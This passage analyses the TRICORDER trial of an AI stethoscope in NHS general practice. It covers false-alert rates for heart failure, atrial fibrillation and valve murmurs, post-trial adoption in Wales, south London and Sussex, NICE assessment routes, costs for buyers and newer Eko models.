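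The randomised comparison cannot show whether false reassurance happened, because clinicians examined too few patients with the stethoscope for skipped blood tests to lower the total number of diagnoses by much. A better check would compare the rate of blood testing among breathless patients with a "normal" result with the rate among similar patients in the control practices. The Discover-NOW records may hold the data for this, though the comparison would still be weakened because clinicians chose whom to examine.

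### Atrial fibrillation

Mandrola reports that, across whole practices, those with the AI stethoscope diagnosed atrial fibrillation at 0.98 times the rate of the others, a figure missing from the abstract. He gives no confidence interval, so it is unclear how large an increase the trial ruled out. The public accounts also do not give the share of atrial fibrillation alerts that were wrong.

A wrong alert for atrial fibrillation is easier to correct than one for heart failure. The clinician can look at the trace in the app and record a standard ECG, sometimes on the same day, without waiting for a specialist. But if the arrhythmia comes and goes, the second ECG may be normal even though the alert was right. The clinician then has to decide whether to order a longer recording.

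For people without symptoms, the larger dispute is whether finding atrial fibrillation helps them. The evidence on screening programmes is mixed, as Kelshiker and colleagues acknowledge in the protocol. Screening finds some people whose episodes are short and rare, and their risk of stroke may be much lower than that of people who are always in atrial fibrillation. Anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding in either group.

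In an invented example, 3 in 100 untreated people with constant atrial fibrillation have a stroke each year, and the drug prevents two-thirds of strokes. Treating 100 of these people would prevent two strokes a year. If the risk is 1 in 100 among people with rare episodes, treating 100 of them would prevent fewer than one stroke a year but could cause just as many serious bleeds. Below some level of stroke risk, treatment is not worthwhile, and researchers disagree about how many people found by screening are below that level.

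The AI stethoscope records for only 15 seconds, so it mostly finds people above that level. It can detect constant atrial fibrillation at every examination, but someone who is in atrial fibrillation 1% of the time has about a 1% chance of an episode during the recording. The people it finds are therefore more likely to benefit from treatment than those found by weeks of continuous monitoring. But a GP could also feel an irregular pulse in these people, so the device may add less to ordinary care.

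The researchers advise examining only patients with symptoms. This would largely avoid the dispute over screening, because an ECG would then be part of investigating an illness. TRICORDER could not settle that dispute, because it counted new diagnoses and its planned outcomes did not include strokes.

### Valve disease

Valve disease was diagnosed equally often in the two arms, with a ratio of 1.00 according to Mandrola, who again gives no interval. False alerts for valve disease could put more pressure on scanning services than those for heart failure, because no blood test filters them first. A GP who accepts a "structural murmur" result has to refer the patient for an echocardiogram or decide that the murmur does not matter.

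In the American study of patients aged 50 or over, referring every flagged patient for a scan would have meant nearly five scans for each case found with the algorithm, and between three and four with the clinicians' ordinary stethoscopes. If only 1% of the people examined had valve disease that a clinician could hear, the algorithm would lead to about 15 scans for each case found.

The European Society of Cardiology reports that the researchers called the loss of specificity "minor" and thought the value of earlier detection should be weighed against it. The fall from 95.6% to 86.9% triples the rate of false alerts among people without audible valve disease, from 4.4% to 13.1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long people already wait for a scan and on what the scan finds. An echocardiogram shows the whole heart, so a scan ordered for a false murmur alert can still reveal a weak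 ventricle.

All three algorithms analyse each recording, so a patient can receive a false alert from any of them. If the heart failure algorithm has a specificity of 80% and the murmur algorithm 86.9%, and their errors are independent, about 30% of patients with neither condition would receive at least one false alert. False alerts from the atrial fibrillation algorithm would add to that figure.

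## Adoption after the trial

In early September 2025, days after the team presented its results in Madrid, Digital Health reported a plan to extend the AI stethoscope to GP practices in Wales, south London and Sussex. The randomised result became public almost five months later. On 29 January 2026, Eko Health announced that the trial's findings had "informed expanded use" of its devices in the same three areas.

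### Wales, south London and Sussex

Eko's announcement appears to be the only public sign that the plan went ahead. It gives no dates, source of funding, or number of practices or devices. It also refers to "Eko AI-enabled devices", which may include models other than the DUO. The bodies that plan and pay for most local NHS care (integrated care boards in England and health boards in Wales) and the local innovation networks do not appear to have published any figures for the three areas, so the expansion could cover a handful of practices or hundreds. They also do not appear to have published any rules on which patients to examine.

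The scale of some other AI tools' rollouts is easier to measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported that the skin cancer software DERM had gone live across 18 trusts in the NHS region that includes Sussex. DERM can discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist, so it may save specialists' time. The AI stethoscope, in contrast, adds a task to a GP's appointment.

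Some of the expansion in Wales may carry out the trial's original plan, which included North Wales. The health board there had already agreed guidelines for using the device, according to a copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah. If all 205 practices in the trial were in London, Welsh practices may now be getting stethoscopes they were due to receive under the original plan. South London and Sussex were not in that plan and would need to agree guidelines of their own.

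Imperial also planned a follow-up study, described in the Health Research Authority's *TRICORDER-PLUS*. Imperial had a limited supply of AI stethoscopes to donate to practices for a targeted heart failure screening programme. A lottery would give each interested practice a 50% chance of receiving them, and Imperial would evaluate the programme over three years. On 9 April 2025, a research ethics committee gave the study an unfavourable opinion, so it could not go ahead in that form. The public summary does not include the committee's reasons.

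Researchers can revise a rejected study and apply again, but it is unclear whether Imperial did. The committee's opinion applied only to the research, so it would not have stopped practices from using donated devices in ordinary care. The devices in the three areas may have come from the donated supply, though the summary names no regions. If they did, their use would not show that any NHS body thought the AI stethoscope worth buying. Supplying every willing practice would not have produced a second randomised comparison, as a lottery would have.

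### Who decides in the NHS

The AI stethoscope has the UKCA mark, so practices can use it without a national NHS decision. Eko Health began selling directly to UK clinicians in April 2025. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Eko Health Launches AI Stethoscope Platform in the UK*, clinicians can buy the newer CORE 500 and a paid membership from the company's website or Amazon UK. An integrated care board or a health board can buy devices for many practices at once.

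NICE can recommend a product to the whole NHS in England. Its HealthTech guidance assesses whether a device or piece of software is safe, effective and worth the cost. NICE does not appear to have assessed AI stethoscopes. Its closest guidance, last reviewed in May 2026, covers the early use of AI software that analyses echocardiograms for heart failure. One of the products NICE considered, Us2.ai, comes from EKO Pte Ltd, which is not the stethoscope company despite the similar name.

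A recent example of the national route is CaRi-Heart, which NICE recommended on 2 December 2026. According to ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026), this software analyses the fat around the coronary arteries on CT scans for signs of inflammation that doctors cannot see, and it can identify a raised risk of heart attack up to ten years in advance. About 300,000 people in England have this kind of scan each year. Around 80% have no significant narrowing of the arteries, but some of this group are still at risk and might benefit from cholesterol-lowering drugs.

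NICE could therefore assess CaRi-Heart for a defined group of patients. CaRi-Heart uses scans that hospitals already perform, and there is a known treatment for patients at risk. The AI stethoscope would be harder to assess because clinicians have to make a new recording, researchers have proposed different groups of patients to examine, and patients with a positive result need more tests to confirm a diagnosis.

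The British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) describes the CaRi-Heart decision as an approval, and ICT&health's headline says the NHS is deploying the software. Hospitals still have to buy it and fit it into how they report scans.

NICE had stronger evidence for another heart failure product, the CardioMEMS sensor, which helps doctors monitor patients at home. Clinical Services Journal's *NICE says paperclip-sized sensor could help thousands monitor heart condition from home* reports that three randomised trials linked it to 34% fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. For the AI stethoscope, NICE would have one large randomised trial in British general practice, which found no increase in diagnoses and has not yet reported costs.

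Screening people without symptoms would involve another national body, the UK National Screening Committee. According to the Health Research Authority, the committee has historically held new general programmes to a high standard, but since 2022 it has also considered targeted screening of high-risk groups. Imperial designed TRICORDER-PLUS around the committee's criteria.

### What a buyer has to weigh

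TRICORDER's practices received their devices free, and no NHS price appears to be public. *FDA Clears AI Stethoscope for Primary Care* (Yesil, 2026) gives a US price of $199 for the CORE 300, Eko's newest model, plus a recurring software subscription of unstated cost. Over several years the subscription could cost more than the hardware. If a practice bought six devices at £150 each, close to the CORE 300's US price, and kept them for five years, the devices would cost £180 a year. At an invented fee of £100 a year per device, the subscriptions would cost £600 a year.

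A buyer should also find out whether results will go straight into the patient's record, the improvement that TRICORDER's clinicians ranked highest. The FDA describes Eko's newer software and two older versions as programs that other software can request results from. A link to GP record systems therefore looks technically possible, but someone would have to build it, test it and get it through NHS security checks. A buyer could make a working link a condition of the contract.

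Training is a continuing cost, because clinicians leave and their replacements need to learn to use the device.

The buyer also needs to know whether local hospitals can handle the follow-up tests. The average practice in the trial made about 133 recordings in a year. At the accuracy reported at launch, and if GPs did not already suspect heart failure in the patients they examined, those recordings would lead to the following tests:

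| Share of examined patients with heart failure | Blood tests per practice | Scans per practice | Scans across 100 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 2% | 28 | 7 | 700 |

These tests follow heart failure alerts only, and murmur alerts would add more scans. If GPs mostly examined patients they already suspected of having heart failure, many of the tests would have happened anyway. If a buyer got practices to use the device three times as often, the number of tests would also roughly triple.

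The choice of patients therefore affects both cost and benefit. Imperial planned TRICORDER-PLUS as a screening programme for people at high risk, some of whom would presumably have had no symptoms. The researchers later advised using the device only for people with symptoms, so buying it for screening would go against their advice. A region that follows the advice would mostly be examining people who should have a blood test whether or not the device gives an alert.

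### Why the £2,500 saving does not yet count

The £2,500 saving that NIHR Imperial BRC gives, if correct, applies only to a patient who would otherwise have been diagnosed in hospital. To estimate the net saving, a buyer would have to multiply it by the number of such patients the device finds, then subtract the cost of devices, subscriptions, staff time and extra tests. TRICORDER did not establish that there were any such patients, so a buyer does not have that number.

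The trial gives a rough upper limit on the saving. The top of its confidence interval was a 2% increase in diagnoses, or about 26 more across 96 practices. If all of them replaced later emergency diagnoses, the total saving would be £65,000, or about £680 per practice. In the invented example above, devices and subscriptions alone would cost £780.

The trial might have missed a shift of up to about 3 percentage points in where patients were diagnosed. A shift of that size would involve about 40 patients and save roughly another £1,000 per practice. A cheap device could therefore conceivably pay for itself, but only if the true effect is near the most favourable end of the range consistent with the trial's results.

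Saving enough to matter nationally would take far more patients. NHS Digital's *TRICORDER case study* puts the cost of heart failure admissions in the UK at more than £2 billion a year. At a saving of £2,500 per patient, the NHS would have to move 40,000 diagnoses out of emergency care to save £100 million, or 5% of £2 billion. That is about 12 times the number of new heart failure diagnoses that all 205 practices in the trial made in a year.

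The trial did not show an increase in diagnoses, which weakens the health argument for the stethoscope as well as the financial one. A health service might reasonably pay for a device that costs more than it saves if it helps patients live longer or better, but that benefit, like the savings, depends on finding patients earlier.

### Newer Eko models

A region buying Eko stethoscopes now might not get the model that most of the trial's results describe:

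| Model | What it records | Conditions those signals could help detect | Place in TRICORDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | Heart sounds and one-lead ECG | All three | Main device |
| CORE 500 | Heart sounds and three-lead ECG | All three | In the registry entry; extent of use unclear |
| CORE 300 | Heart sounds | Valve disease | None |

The FDA cleared the CORE 300 on 23 July 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Eko Health Launches CORE 300*, reported its launch in October and Eko's plans to sell it in the UK, Canada and parts of the European Union. Twisting the chestpiece switches it between ordinary listening, which works even with a flat battery, and a digital mode with noise cancellation and up to 35 times amplification. These features could make clinicians more willing to carry it as their everyday stethoscope, which would remove one of the obstacles they faced in using the DUO.

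The CORE 300 has no ECG, so a GP using it could get only the murmur result. TRICORDER's findings on heart failure and atrial fibrillation do not apply to it, including both the randomised comparison and the higher rates among examined patients.

The FDA cleared the CORE 300 to amplify, filter and transmit body sounds and to calculate heart rate, which is less than the phrase "FDA-cleared AI stethoscope" suggests. It cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to an older Eko model. The performance evidence came from bench tests of the sound, the electrical and mechanical parts, and the heart rate measurement. Eko did not have to show that the device helps clinicians find disease.

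The murmur software received a separate clearance in August 2025. According to the FDA, Eko tested it on 2,460 recordings from 615 people, made with the CORE and CORE 500. The software had a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 86.0% for structural murmurs. Eko's previous software scored 85.8% and 84.5% on the same test set, so the update brought no clear gain in accuracy. The test was easier than ordinary practice because Eko left out 259 recordings that cardiologists could not agree on.

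The newer software can rate a structural murmur as highly or moderately likely, which could help a GP decide what to do. According to the FDA document, an estimated 84% of "high likelihood" results and 49% of "moderate likelihood" results in people aged 60 or over would be correct if a quarter of those tested had structural heart disease. In general practice, the share with disease would usually be much lower. If it were 5%, and the software kept the accuracy it showed in that age group (82.2% sensitivity and 90.9% specificity), about a third of all its alerts would be correct.

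The CORE 500 is closer to the DUO, since it records both sounds and an ECG. But the 2025 software screens for murmurs and atrial fibrillation and gives no result for ejection fraction. A UK buyer would therefore have to check both the stethoscope model and the algorithms included in the subscription.

A device that is easier to use than the DUO might get more use even with the same algorithms, so TRICORDER's overall result does not prove that a newer model would fail. But a seller cannot fairly claim the two- to threefold ratios for a new model while dismissing the randomised result because it came from an older one.

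### Payment in the United States

American hospitals have a financial reason to use Eko's algorithms that British GPs lack. In July 2025, Eko Health announced that the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, had set a payment rate for the company's heart disease detection software, SENSORA, in hospital outpatient care. Hospitals can therefore bill Medicare for using the software, whereas most of a British practice's funding depends on the number and needs of its registered patients.

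A payment like this could increase use, but Medicare pays for the examination whether or not the patient benefits. The payment also does not mean that Medicare judged the software good value by NICE's standards, because NICE weighs the cost against the health gained.

### Reading ordinary ECGs instead

Another approach applies AI to the 12-lead ECGs that clinicians already record. Good News For The UK's *New AI tool identifies heart disease from routine ECG scans* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story from 31 August, describes a tool that detects heart failure and valve disease from a standard ECG in under two seconds. Companies are extending the method to other conditions. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) reports that the US regulator that month cleared software from the company Tempus that looks for high blood pressure in the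 arteries of the lungs.

The two seconds cover only the analysis. Recording a 12-lead ECG takes longer than recording with the AI stethoscope, because the patient has to partly undress and lie down while someone attaches ten electrodes. But NICE already recommends an ECG for people with suspected heart failure, so software that reads it would not add another examination for the GP. Diagnoses rose in the Mayo Clinic trial, which used this approach.

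An ECG cannot record a murmur, so software that looks for valve disease on an ECG has to rely on the disease's electrical effects on the heart. The software also cannot help patients who never have an ECG, whereas the AI stethoscope could detect an unsuspected heart problem when a GP listens to the chest of someone who has come about a cough.
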